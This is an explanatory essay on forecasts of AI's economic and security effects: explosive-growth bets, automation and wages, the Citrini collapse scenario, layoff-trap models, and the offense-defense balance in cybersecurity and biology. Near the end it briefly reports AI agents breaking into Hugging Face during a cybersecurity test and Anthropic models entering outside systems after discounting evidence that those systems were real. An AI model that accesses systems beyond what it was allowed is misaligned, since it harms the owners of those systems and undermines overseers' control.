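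Moll has staked $40,000 on this view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho win $60,000 unless US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. If it does, they pay $240,000 to the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Growth of 10% or 12% would be enough to prove Moll and Imas wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. Even Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, reach 15% only in their extreme scenario.

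### Replies to the weak-links argument

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the Jones–Tonetti model keeps too much fixed. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a set pattern. Firms would instead direct research at the task that holds back the rest, because improving it pays best. AI may also help people with the tasks they still do, which would strengthen these weak links without automating them. Finally, the model leaves out digital workers, which firms could accumulate.

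These are real omissions, but it is hard to know how much they matter. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them. Firms have also long had a strong incentive to improve slow tasks such as nursing and teaching, but have had limited success.

The Jones–Tonetti model can produce fast growth if machines improve quickly enough. If machines keep improving about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Both scenarios use the same low σ, so weak links alone don't determine the forecast.

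Some critics think even the faster version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Those simulations use σ of about 0.6, twice the Jones–Tonetti value.

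### When AI takes over the last human task

The ceiling that weak links put on output depends on how much work still needs people. The table keeps σ at 0.5 and supposes that automated tasks cost nothing:

| Share of original spending on tasks now automated | Maximum rise in output if freed workers stay idle | Maximum rise if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
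| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

A hundredfold rise over 30 years is the 16.6% annual growth that Moll and Imas find implausible. An economy could grow that fast for a generation with people still doing a tenth of its original work, if it automated the rest quickly and moved everyone into what remained. The ceiling therefore doesn't rule out double-digit growth, so Moll and Imas's objection has to rest on how slowly this transition would happen. Ten to 15 years is a short time to automate 90% of an economy.

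If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

If machines take over every task, nothing in the model limits growth, and in the faster version income becomes infinite before 2060. In practice, land, energy or some other scarce input would limit growth first. Erdil and Besiroglu's complaint applies here, because nobody has shown convincingly how much growth those limits would allow. Machines may also never take over every task. If customers want a live musician or a human nurse because that person is human, a better machine doesn't replace them.

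In the slower Jones–Tonetti version, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not a few tasks always need people, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which future was coming. In the long run, nearly all income goes to workers if a few tasks always need people, because machines have made everything else so cheap, but all of it goes to the owners of capital if no task needs people.

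## Job losses, wages and the fear of collapsing demand

Workers who lose their wages when machines take over their tasks are also customers of businesses. In February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research based a scenario of economic collapse on this fact. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its 2026 peak. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction, but several of the companies it named lost value within days. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

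### The loop

In the scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its profits rise, and it buys still more AI. The people it laid off spend less or take worse jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver, and the many new drivers push down pay for all of them. Companies that sell to these people lose sales, so they lay off more staff and buy more AI to protect their profits.

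The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. Lenders to software companies then take losses, and investors start to doubt the country's $13 trillion of mortgages.

Citrini says the loop has "no natural brake". In the feedback formula, that means f is at least 1. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and, as the argument requires, nobody spends the money companies save. If companies cut payroll by 60 cents for each dollar of lost sales, f is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The total loss is 2.2 times the first round of layoffs, which is severe, but the loop dies out. For f to reach 1, companies would have to cut payroll by about $1.11 for each dollar of lost sales. They might do so for a while if falling sales pushed them to automate jobs they would otherwise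 have kept.

In the scenario, AI also improves every quarter whether or not anyone loses a job, so part of the cause lies outside the feedback loop. A series of new shocks can look like a spiral even when the effect of each one fades.

### Where the savings go

In Citrini's example, payroll falls by $30 million and AI spending rises by $15 million. The other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), complains that Citrini never asks what happens to this money. In the scenario, labour's share of US income falls from 56% to 46%. The difference goes to owners of capital, who spend or save it. Their savings can pay for investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars that go into data centres in the scenario.

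Citrini calls the extra output "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. This can't happen, because every dollar of output in the accounts is a dollar of income to someone, and if GDP rises, at least one of consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, made the same objection.

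But the identity doesn't determine whether GDP will rise. It held throughout the Great Depression, when output, income and spending all fell together. It is also consistent with Citrini's scenario, in which real GDP has shrunk for two quarters by mid-2027. Citadel Securities recognises this and says a lasting contraction would require labour income to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. It thinks this is unlikely because owners still spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers do.

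Albrecht also objects that prices act as a brake on the loop. When AI makes a service cheaper, the seller loses revenue, but customers save money and can buy more of that service or something else. Citadel Securities points to another brake, on the supply side. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, which would make computing more expensive. Once computing cost more than a person for a given task, companies would stop replacing people in that task.

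These offsetting effects are real, but neither reply estimates their size or speed. A displaced worker has to pay her mortgage now, while cheaper services and new investment may take years to create a job she can do.

In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith, another economist, separates the claim that AI will destroy many businesses and jobs from the claim that this will crash the economy. Smith takes no side on the first. Citrini gives no explicit model for the second, so readers can't check why the crash happens. Smith sees two vaguely plausible ways it could happen, but thinks neither is very likely and believes policymakers would know how to respond. Citrini answers that interest-rate cuts can't make human intelligence scarce again. That is true, but rate cuts could still support total spending, even if displaced workers never earned their old salaries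 again.

Some critics went further and argued that a collapse in consumption makes no sense. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times argued that companies invest only if they expect people to buy the results (reported in Fortune, 2026). *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026) disputes this, arguing that AI companies could grow by buying energy, machines and services from one another, with no human customers. If so, the fear of collapsing total demand is mistaken, but most people could still have little to spend.

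A milder precedent is the "Engels' pause" of early industrial Britain, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Output per person rose while wages stagnated for decades, but demand did not collapse.

### Why firms might automate too much

Citrini wrote that each company's response was rational but the collective result was catastrophic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this claim in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but loses only a fraction of the worker's spending, because the worker also bought from its rivals.

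In a simple example, an industry has seven identical firms. A worker costs $100,000 a year, and AI can do the same job for $30,000. The cost of installing the AI rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. A laid-off worker replaces 30% of her pay, so she loses $70,000. She would have spent half of that on this industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35,000 in sales, or $5,000 per firm.

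A firm acting alone compares its $70,000 saving with the installation cost plus its own $5,000 of lost sales. It keeps automating until installation costs $65,000, which happens at 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the $35,000 of sales they lose between them and stop at 35%.

In general, let *s* be the saving per job, ℓ the industry's lost sales per job, *N* the number of firms and *k* the cost of installing AI in the hardest job. As long as the answers lie between 0 and 1:

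**share automated by competing firms = (s − ℓ/N) / k**

**share automated by cooperating firms = (s − ℓ) / k**

**gap = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k**

The gap grows with the number of firms:

| Firms in the industry | Share of jobs automated | Yearly gain in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6,125 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4,594 |
| 7 | 65% | $1,625 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

With very many firms, each one ignores the lost sales entirely, and automation ends up adding nothing to profits. A firm that held back would still lose sales to its rivals' layoffs and would also give up its own savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation corrects this. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be $30,000 per automated job, the loss that each layoff imposes on the other six firms. A universal basic income would support living standards but wouldn't change any firm's decision.

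The basic model assumes one industry, one period, fixed wages, and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the gap usually shrinks but doesn't close. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, the seven-firm gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 26. The drop is small because the last jobs to be automated save a firm very little after installation costs, so they add little profit for owners to spend.

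This result depends on the model's assumption that money spent on AI and its installation is lost to the industry. That is reasonable for restaurants in one city, but in a whole economy, the chip makers, electricians and AI companies that receive the money also buy things.

Output doesn't fall in the basic model either. The firms sell the same quantity at a lower price, so part of what they lose is a gain to their customers. The measure of harm counts wages and profit in dollars, so it leaves out that gain.

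The effect would reverse if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs. Each layoff would then raise the industry's sales, and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

### A region with two possible futures

In the layoff trap, a firm profits from automating whatever other firms do. In contrast, *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes service firms whose best choice depends on what other firms choose. A firm with a full team of specialists earns more on each dollar of sales than one that relies mostly on AI, but it has to pay salaries even when business is slow. The firm that relies mostly on AI pays by use.

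The following numbers fit their equations. A full team costs $1 million a year, and automation halves that cost. A firm with a full team spends 25% of its sales on AI fees, and an automated firm spends 50%. Each firm gets $1.6 million in sales from outside the region, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. Sales per firm are $2.1 million if every firm keeps its full team and $1.85 million if every firm automates.

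| What the other firms do | Profit if this firm keeps its team | Profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $575,000 | $550,000 |
| Automate | $387,500 | $425,000 |

No firm gains by switching alone, whether all firms have kept their teams or all have automated, but every firm is better off when all keep their teams. The outcome can depend on expectations, because firms that expect the market to shrink will automate, which shrinks it. Temporary payments from automated firms to firms with teams could move the region back to the better outcome, whereas the layoff trap needs a permanent tax.

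Flexible wages make the trap less likely. Specialists whose wages have fallen are easier to rehire, although they also have less to spend. When wages respond strongly enough, only one outcome is possible.

Demand shrinks here because money leaves the region as fees to a distant AI company and dividends to outside owners. A country that imports its AI could face a similar loss of demand. In the United States, much of that money would stay in the country because many of the AI companies and their shareholders are there.

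Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets all wages and prices adjust and still finds that automation can leave households consuming less. This happens in a stress test where AI makes it harder to move into skilled work, existing equipment quickly becomes obsolete, and few households own the gains. If AI instead makes it easier to move into skilled work, and the other assumptions stay the same, consumption and output are substantially higher. A rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between the bad case and a good one.

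### Lower output without a shortage of customers

GDP could fall even if every dollar of income were spent, because people might become less willing to work. Suppose a fixed stock of machines can either be used by workers or run without them. As AI improves, owners earn more by running the machines without workers, so they leave workers with less equipment. Those workers then produce less per hour, their wages fall, and some decide that working is no longer worth it.

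Let *A* be the output of all the machines when they run alone. With people, output is the square root of machines times labour, and the stock of machines is 1. At the original wage people do half the work they could ever be persuaded to do, and at half that wage they stop. Output, wages and work all start at 100:

| A | Wage | Work done | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 100 | 100 | 100 |
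| 0.6 | 83 | 80 | 93 |
| 0.7 | 71 | 60 | 91 |
| 0.8 | 63 | 40 | 93 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | no one works | 0 | 150 |

Output falls by 9% before it recovers. If people kept working the same hours regardless of the wage, output at *A* = 0.7 would be 6% above the starting level instead. Whether the forecast shows a rise or a fall thus depends on how working hours respond to the wage, which most growth forecasts leave out.

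The example makes that response large. A 1% wage cut at the start reduces work by 1%, and the effect gets stronger as wages fall. In reality, many people can't afford to stop working. The example also holds the number of machines fixed, but high returns would lead owners to build more, so a fall in output is most plausible if AI improves faster than owners can invest. GDP also doesn't count free time. In the example, owners gain more than workers lose, but a government that taxes wages would lose revenue just when workers needed help.

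### The amount of work isn't fixed

People who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment usually begin with the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. People commit it when they subtract the tasks AI can do from today's jobs. Albrecht's example is the cash machine, which was supposed to eliminate bank tellers. It made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

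Economic historians make a version of this response when they point to new tasks for people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income falls at first as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear for people, and at about 60% if new tasks fully balance automation. A forecaster who leaves out new tasks could therefore underestimate labour's income by about a fifth of national income.

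Citrini accepts that technology has created jobs for two centuries but replies that each of those jobs needed a person. If AI can also do the new jobs, an increase in work needn't increase employment. Rejecting the fallacy that the amount of work is fixed doesn't establish who will do the work or for how much.

The standard answer is comparative advantage. Suppose AI is 100 times as productive as a person at programming and 10 times as productive at care. In the time AI takes to provide an hour's worth of human care, it could do ten hours' worth of human programming. A person providing the same care could have done only one hour's worth of programming in that time. People should therefore do the care, even though AI is better at both.

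This argument shows that people can have useful work, but not how much it will pay. If an hour of AI provides as much care as ten hours of human work, customers with no preference for a person will pay a carer at most a tenth of the hourly price of AI. When that price is $200, a carer can earn up to $20 an hour, but if it falls to $1, the limit falls to 10 cents, even though the carer's comparative advantage hasn't changed. Scarce computing power protects wages, as Citadel Securities argued, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper.

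Pascual Restrepo derived a general form of this result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). If AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of income approaches zero because total income grows with computing power and wages don't keep up.

A wage of 10 cents might still buy a good life if AI made everything else nearly free, but food and housing need land and energy, which AI companies also want. Suppose a carer's wage falls to $10,000 a year while demand from data centres and automated factories raises the yearly cost of the land and energy she needs from $8,000 to $15,000. She still has a comparative advantage and a job, but her wage doesn't cover her basic needs. Horses kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after the tractor arrived, but for most of them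 the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

The textbook case for trade assumes that each side could refuse to trade and live as before. A landowner could do that, but someone who owns only her labour has to buy the land's products at whatever price AI companies are willing to pay.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the path to this point in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages depend on a race between automation, which makes labour more abundant in the remaining tasks, and investment, which raises demand for those tasks. If there are always some tasks AI can't do, wages may rise forever. If AI can do everything, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outruns investment. Resources in fixed supply make the decline worse.

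### A falling share can go with a rising wage

Wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions, but people often treat them as the same thing. In the main model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1. Wages can still rise, because AI also makes the economy larger.

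The model's production function gives the point at which wages turn. With other capital held fixed, more AI raises wages as long as σ is below 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to that other capital. If α is a third, the turning point is 3:

| Elasticity between labour and AI | Labour's share | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | rises | rise |
| Between 1 and 3 | falls | rise |
| Above 3 | falls | fall |

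The fall in labour's share of income that Citrini describes, from 56% to 46%, wouldn't by itself mean workers were poorer. If total income grew by more than 22% over the same period, total pay would rise.

### From exposed workers to the whole economy

Most evidence on AI and jobs compares workers whose tasks AI can do with workers whose tasks it can't. Such comparisons can't measure the effect on the whole economy, because anything that changes both groups equally drops out.

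Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs, and a study finds that the exposed group has done worse by 13. At least four histories would produce that result:

| What happened | Exposed jobs | Unexposed jobs | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers lost jobs and found no others | 87 | 100 | −13 |
| Some exposed workers moved into unexposed jobs, and no jobs were lost overall | 93.5 | 106.5 | 0 |
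| Laid-off workers' lost spending cost jobs everywhere | 80 | 93 | −27 |
| Cheaper services raised demand everywhere | 95 | 108 | +3 |

Multiplying the gap by the number of exposed workers gives the right answer only in the first row.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo faced this problem in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared US local labour markets that had more and fewer industrial robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's share of adults in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with an area that had no robots. But robots in Michigan help workers in Texas by making cars cheaper there. Once they allowed for trade between areas, the estimated national effects were 0.2 points and 0.42%, roughly half as large.

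The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they come from a model of how areas trade. They are still negative, so in this case the wider responses reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. The ratio of one half is specific to factory robots and trade between American cities, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio for AI.

The best-known study of AI and employment so far has the same limitation. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to follow US workers after the spread of generative AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The comparison controls for changes that affect a whole firm. This helps rule out other explanations, such as a bad year for technology companies, but it also removes any effect of AI on a firm's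 total hiring. The 13% fall is therefore evidence that AI has changed who gets hired, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed or created.

A finding of no effect should be read with the same care. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to Danish employment records. They found no significant effect on the earnings or hours of workers in 11 exposed occupations, and could rule out average effects above 1%. But if AI had lowered the wages of users and non-users alike, comparing the two groups would not have shown it.

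National statistics include all the responses to AI, but they also reflect everything else that affects the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. These figures don't test Citrini's scenario, because it puts the surge in jobless claims and the recession in 2027.

The low unemployment rate also makes the labour market look better than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and that wages had risen 3% while prices rose 3.7%. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, which is hard to reconcile with more displaced workers giving up their search.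 Retirement or lower immigration could also shrink the labour force. To estimate how much of this is due to AI, economists need a model of how the whole economy responds, so that they can work out what employment and wages would have been without it.

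## Growing attack capability and the response of defenders

Forecasts about cyberattacks and biological weapons have to account for both defenders and attackers, because each side keeps adjusting. This makes them different from forecasts about workers who lose their jobs to AI, who can look for new ones without anyone trying to stop them.

Many people infer that because AI makes attacks easier, harm will rise in proportion, but this assumes that defences stay the same. Others reply that nothing will change because defenders get the same tools, but this ignores the number of weak points, how long repairs take and whether defenders bother to make them. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, illustrates the two views with an imagined quarrel on social media, in which one person warns that AI can help anyone make bioweapons and another answers that he can just ask his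 own AI for a vaccine.

### What defenders will pay

In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok (2024) compares the first inference with old predictions that scarce oil would cause economic collapse. Those forecasters projected rising prices but left out the substitutes and new sources that high prices would encourage. Accurate long-range rifles made presidents easier to kill, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any working defence that cost less than the carrier. The carrier's value is therefore an upper limit on what the drones can cost the navy.

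But a working defence has to exist, and the navy has to get it before the drones arrive. Defenders also tend to count only their own losses. A company has little reason to pay to protect its computers if hacking them would mostly harm other people. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't.

In notes on attack and defence, Cunningham (2025) sets out a standard model of contests that is less reassuring than Tabarrok's argument. Each side buys effort, and the attacker's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If effort costs both sides the same, that chance is 50%. If AI halves both sides' costs, both buy twice as much effort and the chance stays at 50%, which is consistent with the second inference.

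In this model, if AI halves only the attacker's costs, the attacker's chance of success rises to 67%. The defender's best response is to spend 11% less, because each dollar now buys less protection. This makes the harm slightly worse, since the attacker's chance would have been 65% if the defender had kept spending the same amount.

Tabarrok's historical evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* agrees that this stability is interesting but argues that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Cunningham cites a model in which a large advantage for attackers makes wars more likely but also shorter and less costly.

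### When both sides find more flaws

In the contest model, only the ratio of the two sides' efforts matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the total can matter too. One of their examples is the zero day, a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender finds *D*. As long as neither number is more than *N*, the expected number of zero days is:

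**zero days = A × (N − D) / N**

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with ten flaws, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days | If only the attacker finds twice as many | If both sides find twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0 |

When each side finds two flaws, better tools for both help the attacker, though by less than they would if defence stayed fixed. When each side finds four, the same improvement helps the defender. The attacker gains at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has found nearly all of them. Someone who holds defence fixed predicts the third column, and someone who thinks the tools cancel out predicts no change from the second, so both are wrong in every row.

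Garfinkel and Dafoe expect rising investment to favour attackers at first and defenders later wherever a defender can fully protect any single point and, eventually, every point. Until every point is protected, attackers can succeed through the gaps. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940.

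Missile defence is probably an exception to this pattern. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of the interceptors hit, two missiles out of ten get through, and 20 out of 100. Adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't surround itself with interceptors without them getting in each other's way.

The software example assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If developers add flaws as fast as defenders find them, defenders never reach the stage where growth helps them. But automated tools may lead both sides to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this would favour defence even at low levels of effort.

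It also matters whether defenders can fix a weakness permanently. Cunningham argues that better searching helps defenders who can fix the weaknesses they find, but helps attackers when defenders can only monitor those weaknesses. For example, a bank can repair a flaw in its website once, but it has to keep checking for forged emails, and a perfect forgery leaves nothing in the email to detect.

### From discovery to installed repair

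Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as safe once the defender finds it. In practice someone still has to write a repair, test it and install it, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, measures the danger as:

**days exposed = days until the repair is installed − days until an attack is ready**

If the repair comes first, the exposure is zero. Suppose a repair takes 12 days to write and 18 days to test and install, and attackers need 20 days to prepare:

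| What AI speeds up | Attack ready | Repair installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | day 20 | day 30 | 10 |
| Attacks, fourfold | day 5 | day 30 | 25 |
| Attacks and the writing of repairs, fourfold | day 5 | day 21 | 16 |
| Attacks and all repair work, fourfold | day 5 | day 7.5 | 2.5 |

Giving both sides the same AI could increase the exposure by 60% or reduce it by 75%, depending on whether the AI also speeds up testing and installation. Faster attacks can add only so much exposure, because it can't last longer than the repair time. If attackers became four times faster again, the exposure in the second row would rise only from 25 days to about 29. After that, it would depend almost entirely on the defender's speed.

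Some attackers are already close to that limit. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, describes a campaign that began on 31 August. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at flaws made public four days earlier, and the first break-in came less than four hours after the agents started. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. An organisation that took a week to patch the flaws would still have been vulnerable when the campaign began.

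Attackers may not need a public announcement to find a software flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour about it. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret while volunteers prepare a fix, and that practice fails if a rumour is enough for attackers to find the flaw.

Faster discovery can also overwhelm the people who make repairs. A team that can fix 100 flaws a month keeps up if 80 arrive. If AI raises the number arriving to 200, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity reduced measured overall risk to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83. (The paper's abstract gives more credit to weaker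 connections.) Faghani chose the settings for illustration, so the ranking could differ in a real organisation.

Harm can increase even if AI speeds up everything equally. Suppose 100 flaws appear each month and attackers exploit ten of them before anyone installs a repair. If AI triples the rate at which flaws appear and the speed of both attackers and defenders, each flaw still has a one-in-ten chance of being exploited, but attackers now exploit 30 of the 300 flaws that appear each month. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the increase can be more than proportional. But if the extra flaws come from a fixed stock of old code, AI has only made the attacks happen sooner, and fewer will follow later.

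Defenders can also improve without spending more. Yun and colleagues used records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software to test a method of scheduling repairs. With the same maintenance budget, it cut the average number of unrepaired flaws by over 90%. This was a simulation on past data, and real maintainers may not be able to shift their effort as easily. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that finding flaws and repairing them are separate bottlenecks, so AI has to improve both for defenders to stay ahead.

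Software flaws are only one way into a computer system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's estimate that attackers used flaws in 20% of breaches, compared with 22% for stolen or misused login details. The security firm Mandiant puts the share for flaws at 33% in the cases it investigates. If AI doubled the breaches that come through flaws and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 20% on Verizon's figures. The total would rise less if attackers were merely switching from stolen passwords to flaws, and more if AI also helped them steal passwords.

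Defenders also had successes in 2026. The Next Web reported that Google had discovered an AI-assisted attack that criminals planned to use on a large scale, and had told the software's maker in time to prevent it. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and attacks. We can't judge which side is gaining from the faster pace alone, because we would also need to know how many systems remained unrepaired when the attacks came.

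### Adaptation buffers

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few private models and becomes widely available later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use it to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner proposes this because she thinks governments can't keep a fixed level of capability scarce for long. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching last year's best model quickly gets cheaper. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

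The buffer now looks short. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The performance gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

Other measures give longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable because developers can't train their models on the questions.

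Suppose a new private model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a country's hospital software, and the people responsible can repair 100 a month. They will have repaired 400 after four months, 700 after seven, and all of them after ten. To finish in four months, they would have to work two and a half times as fast. A forecaster who knows the lag but not the repair rate can't say whether the defenders have enough time.

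Defenders also need to use the new model during the buffer. If the developer keeps it entirely private, the four months pass without anyone finding the flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered selected organisations early access in 2026. The schools in the August campaign, however, faced flaws that were already public, and their staff needed to install patches within days.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open equivalents, and evaluators can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before the first model has them. She admits the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

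Anyone relying on the buffer also assumes that models do no harm while they are private. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models entered outside systems during tests, after a configuration mistake connected them to the internet. It found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Nobody had released these models to criminals, so a longer delay before open release wouldn't have prevented the intrusions.

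### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible responses by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

Suppose 80 attackers would each disable a hospital for ten days, causing 800 lost days in total. If the risk of prosecution deters half of them, security fixes stop half of the rest, and backup systems halve the length of each shutdown, only 100 days are lost. Each measure only halves the harm, but together they remove seven eighths of it. They would achieve less if a single weakness undermined several of them, for example if the attacks that got past the security fixes could also disable the backups.

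Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while AI's capabilities and spread stay fixed, and say that better adaptation would let society gain more from open models at less risk. If developers respond by releasing more powerful models openly, they will undo some of the reduction in harm, much as a rebound in use offsets part of an energy saving. The outcome may still be good, because people also benefit from the extra models, but a calculation that holds AI fixed would overstate how much harm falls.

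Adaptation can also be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a continuous cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. A four-month buffer leaves little time for even one such cycle, unless institutions have prepared responses beforehand.

### Why biology is harder to defend

A software developer can distribute a finished patch to a million machines at almost no cost, although the owners still have to install it. A vaccine has to pass trials, and then people have to manufacture, transport and inject every dose. AI can shorten the design stage for both, but these later stages limit how much faster design helps.

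*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but it is enough to reject the assumption that defenders with a better AI can always counter an attacker with a weaker one.

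People can partly protect themselves by changing their behaviour while they wait for a vaccine. An outbreak that starts with ten cases and doubles every week reaches about 1.3 million cases in 17 weeks if nobody does anything differently. But many people would stay at home. If that meant cases doubled every two weeks from the start, there would be about 3,600 by then. The forecast depends far more on this response than on the initial number of cases, though people can't stay at home forever and doing so causes serious harm.

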